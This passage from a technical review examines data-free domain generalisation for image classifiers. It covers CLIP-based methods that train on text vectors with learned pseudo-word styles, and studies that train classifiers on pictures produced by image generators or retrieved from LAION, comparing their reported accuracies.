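They also tried averaging past networks and shrinking all the latest network's weights towards zero. The tests covered language modelling, news summarisation and tagging, academic papers, satellite images and decades of yearbook photographs. No method consistently beat using the latest network unchanged, and many did worse. Only shrinking the weights reliably avoided harm. In hindsight, the best $\alpha$ was sometimes negative, meaning that a step back towards the earlier networks would have been better. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) is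 more cautious and forecasts how much weight to give each past network, which keeps the result close to trained networks.

Extrapolation has had more success over short distances within a single training run. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) predicted a language model's later weights from two earlier checkpoints during reinforcement learning. Extrapolating a moderate distance raised scores on competition mathematics, but going further lowered them as errors in the estimated direction grew. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026), a line fitted to the first 75 training steps predicted a change by step 500 that was 2.7 times too large and about 70 degrees away from the true direction (a cosine similarity of 0.35). These errors arose even though the task and training data stayed the same. A new domain may require a change in a direction that none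 of the earlier networks took.

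## Can words stand in for images?

Methods that invert or merge trained classifiers can't be used with only class names, such as "dog" and "horse". CLIP offers another way because it maps text and images into the same vector space. The vector for "a sketch of a dog" can serve as a training example in place of a sketch. Since 2023, several groups have trained classifiers on such text vectors alone and then used them on images.

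### Why a classifier trained on text can work on pictures

CLIP places image vectors and text vectors in separate regions of their shared space, so a picture's vector does not equal its caption's. The distance between the regions is called the modality gap. Training does little to close this gap because CLIP's loss depends only on the differences between similarities, so lowering them all by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

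An invented space with four coordinates shows how classification can survive the gap:

| | Dog | Horse | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "dog" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The word "horse" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A picture of a dog | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A picture of a horse | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

The words "dog" and "horse" have a cosine similarity of 0.64, while the word "dog" and the picture of a dog have only 0.36. The word "dog" is therefore closer to "horse" than to any picture. But the picture of a dog has a similarity of 0 to the word "horse", so zero-shot classification still labels it correctly.

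The same goes for a linear classifier trained on the two words. It has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class and chooses the class with the highest $w_k^\top x$. The "text" coordinate is identical for both words, so it can't separate them, and the "picture" coordinate is always zero, so training provides no information about it. The classifier has to use the first two coordinates, which work equally well for pictures. More generally, if a picture's vector is a text vector plus a fixed gap $g$, the gap changes the difference between the two scores by $(w_{\text{dog}}-w_{\text{horse}})^\top g$, which is zero if the gap is perpendicular to the difference between the weights.

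Cho and colleagues rely on earlier experiments in which classifiers trained on text vectors also worked on image vectors, which is called cross-modal transferability. The actual gap between text and image vectors may not be perfectly constant, and images vary in ways that their captions do not describe.

### How PromptStyler invents styles

PromptStyler, Cho and colleagues' method, trains a classifier on phrases of the form "a $S_i$ style of a dog", where $S_i$ is a pseudo-word. CLIP's text encoder first replaces each word with a list of 512 or 768 numbers, depending on the model. A pseudo-word is such a list that doesn't correspond to any real word. Its numbers start random, and gradient descent adjusts them while CLIP's weights stay fixed. PromptStyler learns 80 pseudo-words, one after another.

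Two losses guide the learning. Write $T(\cdot)$ for the text encoder's output, scaled to length one. The style diversity loss for the $i$-th pseudo-word is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}=\frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\Big|\,T(\text{a }S_i\text{ style of a})^{\top}\,T(\text{a }S_j\text{ style of a})\Big|$$

It is zero when the new style's vector is perpendicular to those of all earlier styles. On its own, this loss can produce pseudo-words that drown out the noun. The content consistency loss prevents that. Let $z_{imn}$ be the cosine similarity between "a $S_i$ style of a [class $m$]" and the bare name of class $n$. With $N$ classes,

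$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(z_{imm})}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(z_{imn})}$$

This loss is small when each styled phrase is closer to its own class name than to any other. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.

Suppose there are two classes, dog and horse, and two styles, with $S_1$ already learned. The style vector of $S_2$ starts with a similarity of 0.7 to that of $S_1$, so the style loss is 0.7. Each styled phrase, such as "a $S_2$ style of a dog", has a similarity of 0.8 to its own noun and 0.6 to the other, so the content loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.2})\approx0.60$. Training might then turn $S_2$ away from $S_1$ until the style loss is 0.1. If that made each phrase equally similar to both nouns, the content loss would rise to 0.69. If it made each phrase closer to the wrong noun by 0.2, the content loss would rise to 0.80.

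This gives four labelled vectors, a dog and a horse in each of the two styles. With 80 styles, PACS gives 560 vectors and DomainNet 27,600. PromptStyler trains a linear classifier on these vectors with a loss called ArcFace, which adds 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the angle between a vector and the weights of its correct class. The classifier must therefore separate the classes by a clear margin to achieve a low loss.

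Training takes about half an hour on one graphics processor, after which PromptStyler no longer needs the text encoder. At test time, the image encoder turns a sketch into a vector, and the classifier scores that vector as if it had come from a phrase. Cho and colleagues report that PromptStyler runs 243 times faster than CLIP on DomainNet, but their version of CLIP apparently encoded all 345 class names again for every picture. In a later comparison by Chen and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP took 6.1 milliseconds per PACS picture and PromptStyler took 7.1.

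### How much the styles contribute

Cho and colleagues averaged accuracy over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet for CLIP models with three image encoders, listed from smallest to largest: ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14.

| Image encoder | CLIP, class name only | CLIP, "a photo of a ..." | PromptStyler |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.2 | 72.3 | 74.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

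PromptStyler's lead over the better prompt shrank from 2.4 points to 0.9 as the encoder improved. Sketches account for much of the gain on PACS. Accuracy on sketches rose from 79.3% to 84.9% with ResNet-50 and from 88.2% to 92.3% with ViT-B/16, but stayed at 95.5% with ViT-L/14. On DomainNet's quick drawings, accuracy rose only from 5.9% to 6.1% with ResNet-50 and fell slightly with both larger encoders.

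An ablation with ResNet-50 raises doubts about how much the learned styles contribute. Untrained random pseudo-words scored 72.8%, more than zero-shot CLIP. Training them with only the diversity loss gave 73.2%, with only the content loss 73.6%, and with both 74.7%. Replacing ArcFace with an ordinary softmax loss lowered the full method's score to 73.7%, a drop about half as large as the gain from training the styles.

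Other groups' reruns of PromptStyler give smaller gains. *DPStyler* (Tang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports 73.3%, 79.8% and 82.2% with the three encoders. The last score is below the 82.5% it reports for zero-shot CLIP. In the same paper, drawing new random pseudo-words in every pass through the training data gave 73.2% with ResNet-50, practically the same as PromptStyler's trained pseudo-words. *PromptTA* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), whose rerun used the ordinary loss, reports 73.9%, 80.4% and 83.6%, which is 0.8 to 1.5 points above its own zero-shot scores.

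A random pseudo-word is more likely to help by making the classifier less dependent on the exact phrase around the noun than by imitating an unseen domain, because nothing makes it resemble pencil or watercolour. Radford and colleagues got a similar benefit from averaging 80 differently worded prompts. The two losses make the trained styles differ from one another and keep the noun recognisable, but they don't make the styles realistic, because neither loss compares a style with a real picture. In terms of the earlier theory, the 80 styles are draws from a substitute meta-distribution whose distance from the real one is unknown.

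### The failure on wildlife cameras

The approach fails on Terra Incognita, where the animals are often small and the backgrounds cluttered. Cho and colleagues compared PromptStyler with GVRT, a method trained on real pictures from the other three camera locations. Both used a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet for GVRT and with CLIP for PromptStyler.

| Unseen location | CLIP, "a photo of a ..." | PromptStyler | GVRT, trained on real images |
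|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 | 13.8 | 53.9 |
| 38 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 41.8 |
| 43 | 32.9 | 38.0 | 58.2 |
| 46 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 38.0 |
| Average | 23.8 | 30.5 | 48.0 |

PromptStyler improved on zero-shot CLIP at every location but scored 17.5 points below GVRT on average. The gap was small at one location and 40 points at another. Cho and colleagues suspect that these pictures differ greatly from anything in CLIP's training data, and hope that better vision-language models will solve the problem.

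Better image encoders alone may not be enough. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for two classifiers that use the same ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. One is a zero-shot classifier whose weights come from words. The other is a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's image vectors for real pictures from the source domains. Neither had any pictures from the target domain.

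| Where the weights come from | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 96.1 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 34.4 |
| Pictures from other domains | 97.2 | 83.4 | 82.3 | 57.3 |

Words work almost as well as pictures on the first three benchmarks, but are 23 points worse on Terra Incognita, even though the image encoder is the same. CLIP's image vectors therefore contain much information about these animals that the class names do not capture. Adapting the image encoder to the source pictures improved results further, and the best method in the comparison reached 75.1%.

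(On DomainNet, the same comparison gives 49.7% for words and 58.2% for pictures. But other groups measured about 57% for zero-shot CLIP with this encoder, so most of that gap may come from the low zero-shot score.)

Most later work on text-based methods omits this test. The papers on DPStyler, PromptTA and the two 2026 methods described below all use the four benchmarks on which PromptStyler did well, and none reports a score for Terra Incognita. Qiao and colleagues leave it out even though their motivating example is wildlife detection.

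### Other ways to make styles

DPStyler replaces all 80 styles in every pass through the training data. It draws random pseudo-words half the time and otherwise blends the vectors of real adjectives, such as "white" and "cartoon". Blending can only produce mixtures of styles that already have names.

Tang and colleagues also add a small network, the style remover, which changes the strength of each component of a vector. A text vector $v$ becomes

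$$R(v)=v+a(v)\odot v$$

where $a(v)$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each component, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. To train $R$, they measure how similar its output is to each of the 80 style vectors, convert the similarities to probabilities $p_j$, and minimise $\sum_j p_j\log p_j$. With two styles, this sum is $-0.33$ if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and reaches its minimum of $-0.69$ if they are equal. Training therefore favours outputs from which the style is hard to guess. At test time the same network processes image vectors, on the assumption that style occupies the same components there.

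DPStyler's components contribute unequally. A classifier trained on class names alone scored 70.9% with ResNet-50. Adding the changing styles gave 73.7%, the style remover raised this to 74.0%, and combining classifiers trained with three prompt templates brought it to 74.4%. The best template varied between datasets. The full method scored 73.8% when it kept the initial styles throughout.

DPStyler also improved results when the background changed instead of the artistic style. On NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in settings such as grass, water and dim light, it beat zero-shot CLIP by 2.3 points with ResNet-50 and by about half a point with the larger encoders.

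PromptTA keeps PromptStyler's learned styles but treats the 80 vectors for each class as samples from a bell-shaped distribution. It estimates the distribution's mean and spread, then draws new vectors from it during training. The new vectors fill in the region that the learned styles already cover and seldom fall far outside it.

Zhang and colleagues also store the vectors of phrases such as "a painting of a dog" for 11 named domains, and add a score based on an input's similarity to these phrases. On PACS, this raised accuracy from 92.5% to 93.6%, while drawing extra vectors raised it only to 93.2%. But the 11 names include photo, painting, cartoon and sketch, the four domains of PACS, so the developers had the target domain's name even though they had no pictures from it. This is reasonable if they know to expect sketches, but it does not help with a domain that nobody listed.

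Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *BatStyler*, ran PromptStyler with up to 1,000 ImageNet class names and found that its styles became more alike as the number of classes grew. Each extra class name further constrains how a pseudo-word may affect the class names, which leaves less freedom to make the styles different. To counter this, they group similar class names and ask GPT-4 what each group has in common. For example, "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" become "cat", and the pseudo-words need to preserve only the coarser names.

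BatStyler also aims for evenly spaced styles instead of perpendicular ones. It starts from $K$ template vectors in which every pair has a cosine similarity of

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

the lowest value that all pairs can share. Xu and colleagues argue that 80 perpendicular vectors leave much of a 1,024-dimensional space uncovered. That is true, but their templates hardly change this. For $K=80$ the similarity is $-0.013$, an angle of 90.7 degrees instead of 90, and the 80 templates span only 79 dimensions. The more practical benefit is speed, since fixed templates make it possible to train all the styles at once. Xu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on datasets with many classes and similar results on those with few.

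Qiao and colleagues train nothing. They ask GPT-4o for 30 visual domains and a description of each class in each domain, such as a pencil sketch of a horse with light shading. Let $t_i$ be the $i$-th component of the vector for "a photo of a horse", and $t_{i,d}$ the same component for the description in domain $d$. Each component gets the score

$$s_i=\Big(\sum_{d}t_i\,t_{i,d}\Big)\exp\big(-\mathrm{Var}_d(t_{i,d})\big)$$

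The sum is large if the component contributes consistently to the similarity between the descriptions and the class. The exponential is meant to penalise components that change from domain to domain. The method sorts the scores, cuts the list where their curve bends most sharply, and compares images with the class using only the components above the cut.

The method averages 75.8% with ResNet-50 and 82.2% with ViT-B/16 across the four benchmarks, the best scores among the text-only methods here. The published gain over zero-shot CLIP is overstated, though. The zero-shot baseline on VLCS is 76.7% with ViT-B/16, which matches what other papers report for the bare class name, while the prompt "a photo of a" gives about 82%. Against the stronger prompt, the average gain with ViT-B/16 is about 2.6 points instead of 4.7.

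As the formula is printed, the penalty should hardly affect which components rank highest. CLIP's text vectors have length one, so with 512 components the average squared component is about 0.002. The average variance can't exceed that, so the typical penalty factor is at least 0.998. Yet in the ablation, adding the penalty to the similarity score raised accuracy on VLCS from 81.8% to 86.1%. Perhaps the experiments rescaled the variances in a way that the formula omits.

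### Refining the prompt on each test picture

Domain Prompt Learning, a 2026 method by Chen and colleagues, uses the unlabelled test image to choose and adjust a style. It first learns a set of pseudo-words from text: 2 for VLCS, 10 each for PACS and DomainNet, and 50 for OfficeHome. As in PromptStyler, one loss pushes the styles apart. The other pulls phrases in the same style together whatever their class, which is almost the opposite of what PromptStyler's content loss does.

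When a picture arrives, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the pseudo-word $S^*$ whose style vector is most similar to the picture's vector.
2. Make many altered copies of the picture and classify each with the prompt "a $S^*$ style of a [class]".
3. Keep the most confident predictions, usually a tenth of them, and average them into probabilities $\bar p_m$.
4. Adjust $S^*$ in two steps to reduce the entropy $-\sum_m\bar p_m\log\bar p_m$, a measure of uncertainty.
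5. Classify the picture with the adjusted prompt, then discard the adjustment.

Suppose the predictions for the copies of a sketched horse average 60% horse and 40% dog, for an entropy of 0.67. Moving to either 90% horse or 90% dog reduces the entropy to 0.33. The procedure makes the prediction more confident, which helps only if the initial prediction already favours the correct class.

With ViT-B/16, the method averaged 82.0%, compared with 79.6% for zero-shot CLIP. The text-only stage alone, without the adjustment to test pictures, reached 75.8%, which is below zero-shot CLIP. This may be because the second loss makes phrases cluster by style, but the classifier needs them to cluster by class.

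With the largest encoder, Domain Prompt Learning scored 83.3% and an earlier method, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), scored 84.1%. TPT adjusts several prompt words to each picture without learning styles beforehand. The whole gap comes from VLCS, where Domain Prompt Learning scored 78.9% and TPT scored 83.8%. VLCS contains only photographs, so "a photo of a" already suits them well, and changing the style may reduce accuracy.

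The table gives average scores over the four benchmarks. Cho and colleagues measured the CLIP scores, and Chen and colleagues measured the TPT scores. Unless marked otherwise, every other row comes from the paper that introduced the method. The average for Qiao and colleagues is calculated from their scores on the individual benchmarks.

| Method | Uses the test picture to adjust | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
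|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, "a photo of a ..." | no | 72.3 | 79.6 | 83.0 |
| PromptStyler | no | 74.7 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| PromptStyler, rerun by Tang and colleagues | no | 73.3 | 79.8 | 82.2 |
| PromptStyler, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | no | 73.9 | 80.4 | 83.6 |
| DPStyler | no | 74.4 | 80.7 | 83.6 |
| PromptTA | no | 74.9 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| Feature refinement (Qiao and colleagues) | no | 75.8 | 82.2 | not reported |
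| TPT | yes | 73.8 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Domain Prompt Learning | yes | 74.9 | 82.0 | 83.3 |

DPStyler and PromptTA improve on PromptStyler only when compared with their developers' reruns of it. Compared with PromptStyler's published figures, DPStyler is slightly worse with all three encoders, and PromptTA is 0.2 points better with one encoder and equal with the other two. With the largest encoder, every method in the table is within about a point of the plain prompt. Switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-L/14 raises the plain prompt's score by almost 11 points, far more than any of these methods adds.

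Adjusting to each picture also takes time. With ViT-B/16 on PACS, Domain Prompt Learning took 170.5 milliseconds per picture, about 28 times as long as zero-shot CLIP, and TPT took 462.8 milliseconds.

### How much visual style does a text vector contain?

All methods that simulate styles assume that changing words can imitate a change in how pictures look. Lyou and colleagues tested a closely related idea. They had a vision-language model caption PACS pictures from all four domains, passed the captions through several text encoders, and measured how much information the resulting vectors contained about the class and the domain. They used normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the vectors contain no information about a label. The domain score was close to zero for the text encoders, including CLIP's, whereas the image encoders' vectors contained plenty of information about the domain.

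They regard this as an advantage of text. Their method trains an image encoder on real source pictures and uses the fixed text vector of each class as a target, so that sketches and photographs of a horse are mapped to the same place. With CLIP's ViT-B/16, it averaged 86.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 79.2% for the best rival. The method still needs labelled source pictures, so the words don't replace images. On OfficeHome, with a ResNet-50, even random target vectors gave 76.6%, compared with 79.0% for text vectors. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, random targets did much worse, at 36.4% against 58.3%.

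The same finding is a problem for PromptStyler and its successors. If the vectors for "a sketch of a horse" and "a photo of a horse" are almost identical, a classifier trained on both is barely exposed to the difference between sketches and photographs. The finding would also undermine the feature refinement of Qiao and colleagues, which assumes that components that are stable across descriptions are also stable across pictures. A component could be stable across descriptions only because text vectors barely reflect the change from one kind of picture to another.

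Despite this finding, text vectors can still reflect style. The captioning model was told to write a short, clear caption and was not asked to describe the style. When a phrase names a style directly, CLIP's text vector does reflect it. Tang and colleagues compared PACS pictures with phrases such as "a picture with a cartoon-like style" and found that the similarities could indicate a picture's domain. Cho and colleagues used an image generator to draw cats from six of their learned pseudo-words and got visibly different styles. Style is probably a small part of a text vector compared with content, which would explain why it barely affects a measurement on ordinary captions and why methods that depend on it gain so little.

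Another objection is that words leave out much of what changes between real domains. People rarely mention motion blur, sensor noise or the fine texture of a scan in a caption, and a phrase like "a blurry photo" covers many kinds and degrees of blur. Blur doesn't change the prediction if it moves a picture's vector perpendicular to the differences between the classifier's weights, as the constant gap did in the four-coordinate example. But if blur makes a dog's vector more like a horse's, the classifier may get it wrong, and text vectors that don't respond to blur in the same way can't be used to correct the error.

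PACS tests this objection only weakly, because all four of its styles have common names. Two hospital scanners may differ in ways that have no name, and a developer who has never seen the second scanner's images would not know what to write in the prompt.

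## Can a language model invent the missing domains?

An image generator can turn a phrase such as "a sketch of a horse" into a picture, and a classifier can train on that picture as if it were real. The classifier then doesn't have to rely on text vectors, which contain little information about how pictures look. Li and colleagues (2024) use a language model to choose what the generator should draw, by proposing domains based on its general knowledge. These proposals serve as the substitute meta-distribution in their error bound.

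### From a class name to a training picture

For the class "horse", the method goes like this:

1. Give GPT-4 a role and a description of the task, and ask for the most plausible settings in which a horse would appear. The answers might include a pasture, a racecourse and a mountain trail.
2. For each setting, ask GPT-4 to write several prompts for an image generator. One might describe a brown pack horse walking through fresh snow at dusk.
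3. Generate pictures from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.
4. Use CLIP to discard distorted pictures and pictures without a horse, which raised accuracy by about a point.
5. Label the remaining pictures "horse" and add them to the training set.

Each picture is generated for a known class, so nobody has to label it by hand. After generating pictures for every class, Li and colleagues train a ResNet-50 on them with ERM.

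They also tried asking GPT-4 for one list of domains for the whole dataset, and filling in a fixed template instead of having GPT-4 write the prompts. Asking class by class and using GPT-4's prompts worked best overall. Their explanation is that few settings are plausible for every class, especially when there are many classes.

Asking a language model for domains one class at a time may put all the horses in pastures and all the dogs in living rooms, which lets the classifier tell them apart by the grass. Likewise, if all the dogs are photographs and all the horses are sketches, the classifier can tell them apart by style. Real target domains contain every class, so a domain with only horses imitates them poorly.

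The invented domains also differ in kind from those in PACS, which are styles of picture. GPT-4 has to name places where a horse would realistically be, such as a pasture, though the published examples include a fairytale domain.

### Results with three, one and no real domains

Li and colleagues tested the generated pictures in three situations: added to all the real domains except the target, added to a single real domain, and on their own. They ran each test with ordinary ERM and with weight averaging. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights, $\bar\theta$, and updates it after each training step:

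$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\beta\bar\theta+(1-\beta)\theta$$

With $\beta$ slightly below 1, the copy changes slowly and smooths out the fluctuations of training.

The averages below are calculated from their scores on VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome, the three benchmarks on which they ran every test.

| Training pictures | ERM | ERM with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| One real domain | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Generated pictures only | 72.8 | 78.1 |
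| One real domain and generated pictures | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| Three real domains | 75.5 | 79.0 |
| Three real domains and generated pictures | 78.8 | 81.7 |

Generated pictures helped most with only one real domain, raising ERM's average from 58.4% to 75.0%. But generated pictures alone reached 72.8%, so the real domain added little. With weight averaging on VLCS, adding a real domain to the generated pictures lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 78.0%.

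The improvement over a full set of real domains was smaller but consistent. With DomainNet included, ERM's average rose from 67.5% to 70.4%. The gain ranged from 1.3 points on VLCS to 5.2 on OfficeHome.

The test without any real pictures is the one that matters most for data-free generalisation. These are the results with weight averaging, next to zero-shot CLIP from the same paper:

| Benchmark | Classes | Generated pictures only | Real domains | Difference | Zero-shot CLIP |
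|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 5 | 79.9 | 78.8 | +1.1 | 80.1 |
| PACS | 7 | 86.9 | 87.8 | −0.9 | 96.2 |
| OfficeHome | 65 | 67.4 | 70.5 | −3.1 | 83.0 |
| DomainNet | 345 | 30.3 | 46.0 | −15.7 | 58.5 |

Li and colleagues describe the gap to training on real domains as less than 1%, which is true of VLCS and PACS but not of OfficeHome or DomainNet. Generated images outperformed real ones on VLCS, but that result depended on weight averaging. With ordinary ERM, generated images did worse than real ones on all four benchmarks, including VLCS (73.9% against 77.2%).

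The gap widens as the number of classes grows, though four benchmarks are too few to establish a trend, and DomainNet also has far more real training pictures than the others. A link is plausible, because a generator can probably draw a recognisable horse more reliably than it can draw 345 kinds of object without mixing some of them up.

Zero-shot CLIP did better on every benchmark, averaging 79.5% against 66.1% for the network trained on generated images. The two networks differ too much for this result to show which training method is better, but the method uses CLIP as a filter, so anyone who can run it already has a more accurate classifier. The generated images might still be useful for training a smaller network, or as extra data for fine-tuning CLIP. Fine-tuning CLIP on real domains gave an average of 80.6%, and adding the generated images raised it to 81.8%.

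The ResNet-50 also had the benefit of ImageNet pretraining, which covers many breeds of dog and a class of horse.

### How much do the invented domains add?

Any extra pictures might help, even if a language model didn't choose their settings. To test this, Li and colleagues added different kinds of generated pictures to three real domains, using weight averaging in every case.

| Added to the real domains | VLCS | PACS |
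|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.8 | 87.8 |
| Pictures from the prompt "An image of [class]" | 79.3 | 88.0 |
| Pictures from GPT-4's prompts, without asking for new domains | 79.3 | 88.5 |
| Pictures from GPT-4's invented domains | 80.2 | 90.3 |

The invented domains gave an average gain of about 2 points, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4's prompts alone. Standard ways of altering the existing pictures did no better than those prompts. Inventing domains therefore helps, but only a little, and perhaps by less than the table's figures. On PACS, accuracy averaged 89.9% when the GPT-4 queries were repeated and 89.7% when the image generation was repeated.

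The choice of language model also affected the result. On PACS, domains from Llama-70B gave 89.3%, those from Mixtral-8x7B gave 89.2%, and those from the smaller Llama-13B gave 88.7%, only 0.2 points above the 88.5% from GPT-4's prompts without invented domains.

In another test, they kept adding domains with 64 pictures each, and accuracy kept rising. When they added the same number of pictures from the two simpler kinds of prompt, accuracy stopped rising and then fell. The error bound would lead us to expect this, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the domains, because every new domain also comes with new prompts. The benefit could come from more varied wording.

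All these comparisons included real pictures from three domains, so they don't show how much the invented domains contribute when there are no real pictures, the case where invented domains should matter most. Ren, Li and Deng report in *Language-Guided Diffusion for Domain Generalization* that a similar method, which uses CLIP to check the variety of the pictures, beats traditional augmentation on PACS.

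Li and colleagues cite sample pictures as evidence that the new domains are not blends of the benchmark's domains. That seems right, but it shows only that the domains are new to the benchmark. The generator must have learned what a fairytale illustration looks like from its own training pictures, and it seems unable to produce some styles. *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) describes an attempt to recreate PACS domains with Stable Diffusion 2.1, guided by a classifier trained on the target domain. It reports good results for paintings and cartoons but lists sketches as a failure.

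### Training from scratch on generated pictures

Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022), in *Fake it till you make it*, removed the advantage of ImageNet pretraining by training a ResNet-50 from random weights on pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from ImageNet class names. They then tested it on real photographs. Most of their experiments used a subset of 100 classes with about 127,000 pictures.

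The most important setting turned out to be the guidance scale. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps, 50 in this case. At each step it predicts the noise in the current image $x$ twice, with the prompt and without it, and combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x)+s\,\big[\epsilon(x,\text{prompt})-\epsilon(x)\big]$$

A large guidance scale $s$ exaggerates the effect of the prompt, which makes the pictures cleaner and more alike. Lowering $s$ from the usual 7.5 to 2 made the pictures look slightly worse but raised the classifier's accuracy from 43.1% to 63.5%.

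| Training pictures, 100 classes | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Generated from class names, $s=7.5$ | 43.1% |
| Generated from class names, $s=2$ | 63.5% |
| Generated from class names and definitions, $s=2$ | 64.8% |
| The same, with 10 times as many pictures | 72.4% |
| The same, with 50 times as many pictures | 73.3% |
| Real photographs | 87.4% |

On all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, classifiers trained on generated pictures reached 42.9% accuracy, compared with at least 76.1% for those trained on real ones. The gap again grew with the number of classes. Some mistakes came from ambiguous names. For the dog breed "papillon", the generator produced butterflies, because "papillon" is French for butterfly. Adding the parent category or a dictionary definition fixed the worst cases.

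One of their experiments comes close to testing invented domains. They asked for each object "inside" each of 365 scenes, such as rooms and landscapes, without checking whether the combination was plausible. At a guidance scale of 2, adding the scenes made little difference on ordinary photographs (63.1% against 63.4% without them). On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 21.9%. On sketches it fell slightly, from 39.2% to 38.7%. Varied settings seem to help with unusual photographs, but there is little reason to expect new backgrounds to help a classifier recognise objects in a new style.

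The generated pictures that helped most with style may have been unintended illustrations. With 100 classes, a classifier trained on pictures generated from bare class names scored 41.8% on sketches, compared with 39.1% for one trained on real photographs. Adding definitions lowered the score to 33.8%, although it helped on photographs. Sariyildiz and colleagues noticed that bare names sometimes produced illustrations, for example of pirate ships, and that definitions made the pictures look more like photographs. The illustrations probably helped the classifier recognise sketches. With 1,000 classes, the advantage disappeared, and training on generated pictures gave 16.6% on sketches, compared with at least 24.1% for real photographs.

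The networks did much better as a source of features. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained a new linear classifier on real pictures for each of ten other datasets. The network trained on generated pictures averaged 68.4%, compared with 66.5% for the better of two networks trained on real pictures. This helps only someone who has at least a few labelled pictures to train the classifier on.

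### Why more pictures eventually stop helping

Generating more pictures makes up for some of their lower quality, but the gains shrink. In experiments by Sariyildiz and colleagues, the first tenfold increase added 7.6 points, and a further fivefold increase added 0.9.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, measured this over a wider range, using three generators and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Between 125,000 and 4 million generated pictures, the classifier's loss $L$ on real photographs followed a power law in the number of pictures $D$:

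$$L\propto D^{-k}$$

If $k$ were 0.1, ten times as many pictures would reduce the loss by 21%. Real photographs generally had a larger $k$, so each increase in their number helped more. Beyond about 4 million generated pictures, the improvement slowed. A larger classifier roughly followed the power law up to 8 million, so the slowdown was partly due to the classifier's size.

Generated pictures fell behind mainly because the generators could not draw some classes correctly. For those classes, additional pictures mostly repeated the error. Inventing more settings for an obscure tool, for example, does not help if the generator draws the wrong tool in all of them. The generators' errors are consistent with a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge, that language models and image generators are biased towards common objects.

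Generated pictures were more competitive as training data when the test pictures looked unlike the real training photographs. On sketches and on ImageNet-R, which contains art, toys and other renditions, models trained on large generated sets sometimes did better than models trained on the real ImageNet training set. The best prompts for these tests were the 80 phrasings that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification, probably because several of them name a style, such as a sketch or a cartoon. For ordinary photographs, the best prompts were captions of real ImageNet pictures, which are unavailable in a data-free setting.

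Fan and colleagues also trained CLIP models from scratch. With 1 million captions, average zero-shot accuracy on 15 datasets was 7.9% with generated pictures, 9.9% with real ones and 16.5% with both. With 371 million captions, the three scores were 48.8%, 65.7% and 66.1%. Adding generated pictures to real ones helped when real ones were scarce, but made almost no difference when real ones were plentiful.

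### Retrieving real pictures instead

Stable Diffusion learned to draw horses from captioned pictures on the internet. Someone with access to those pictures could search them for horses instead of generating new images. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and LAION-2B, the public collection of about 2 billion image-text pairs on which the model was trained.

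For the generated set, a language model wrote captions for each class and Stable Diffusion generated pictures from them. For the retrieved set, the researchers searched LAION-2B for captions containing the class name, or pictures and captions whose CLIP vectors were close to that of the class name. They removed copies of test pictures. In both sets, they kept the 30% of pictures in each class that best matched the class name according to CLIP, then used those pictures to fine-tune a CLIP model.

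Generated pictures succeeded most clearly on a set of aircraft types. The accuracies below are for a linear classifier trained on features that the fine-tuned CLIP model extracted from real aircraft pictures.

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.9% |
| Generated | 139,000 | 68.7% |
| Generated | 250,000 | 70.7% |
| Generated | 500,000 | about 72% |
| Retrieved | 15,000 | about 72% |
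| Retrieved | 139,000 | 82.7% |

A model needed fine-tuning on 500,000 generated pictures to match one fine-tuned on 15,000 retrieved pictures, and it did so only with the help of a classifier trained on real pictures. In zero-shot classification, the relevant test for someone without labelled pictures, the model fine-tuned on retrieved pictures scored 39.5% and the other 28.9%. Geng and colleagues think this is because the generated aircraft looked like aircraft in general but had the wrong details. For example, an Airbus A320 should have one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often didn't.

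On the other four datasets, retrieved pictures also did at least as well as generated ones. Adding generated pictures of aircraft to the full retrieved set made the results worse.

To find the cause, the researchers then added noise to retrieved pictures and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which introduced the generator's flaws but kept the original composition. Any amount of this lowered accuracy on aircraft, but even heavily altered pictures were better for training than fully generated ones. The fully generated pictures must therefore have had problems with their content as well as their rendering.

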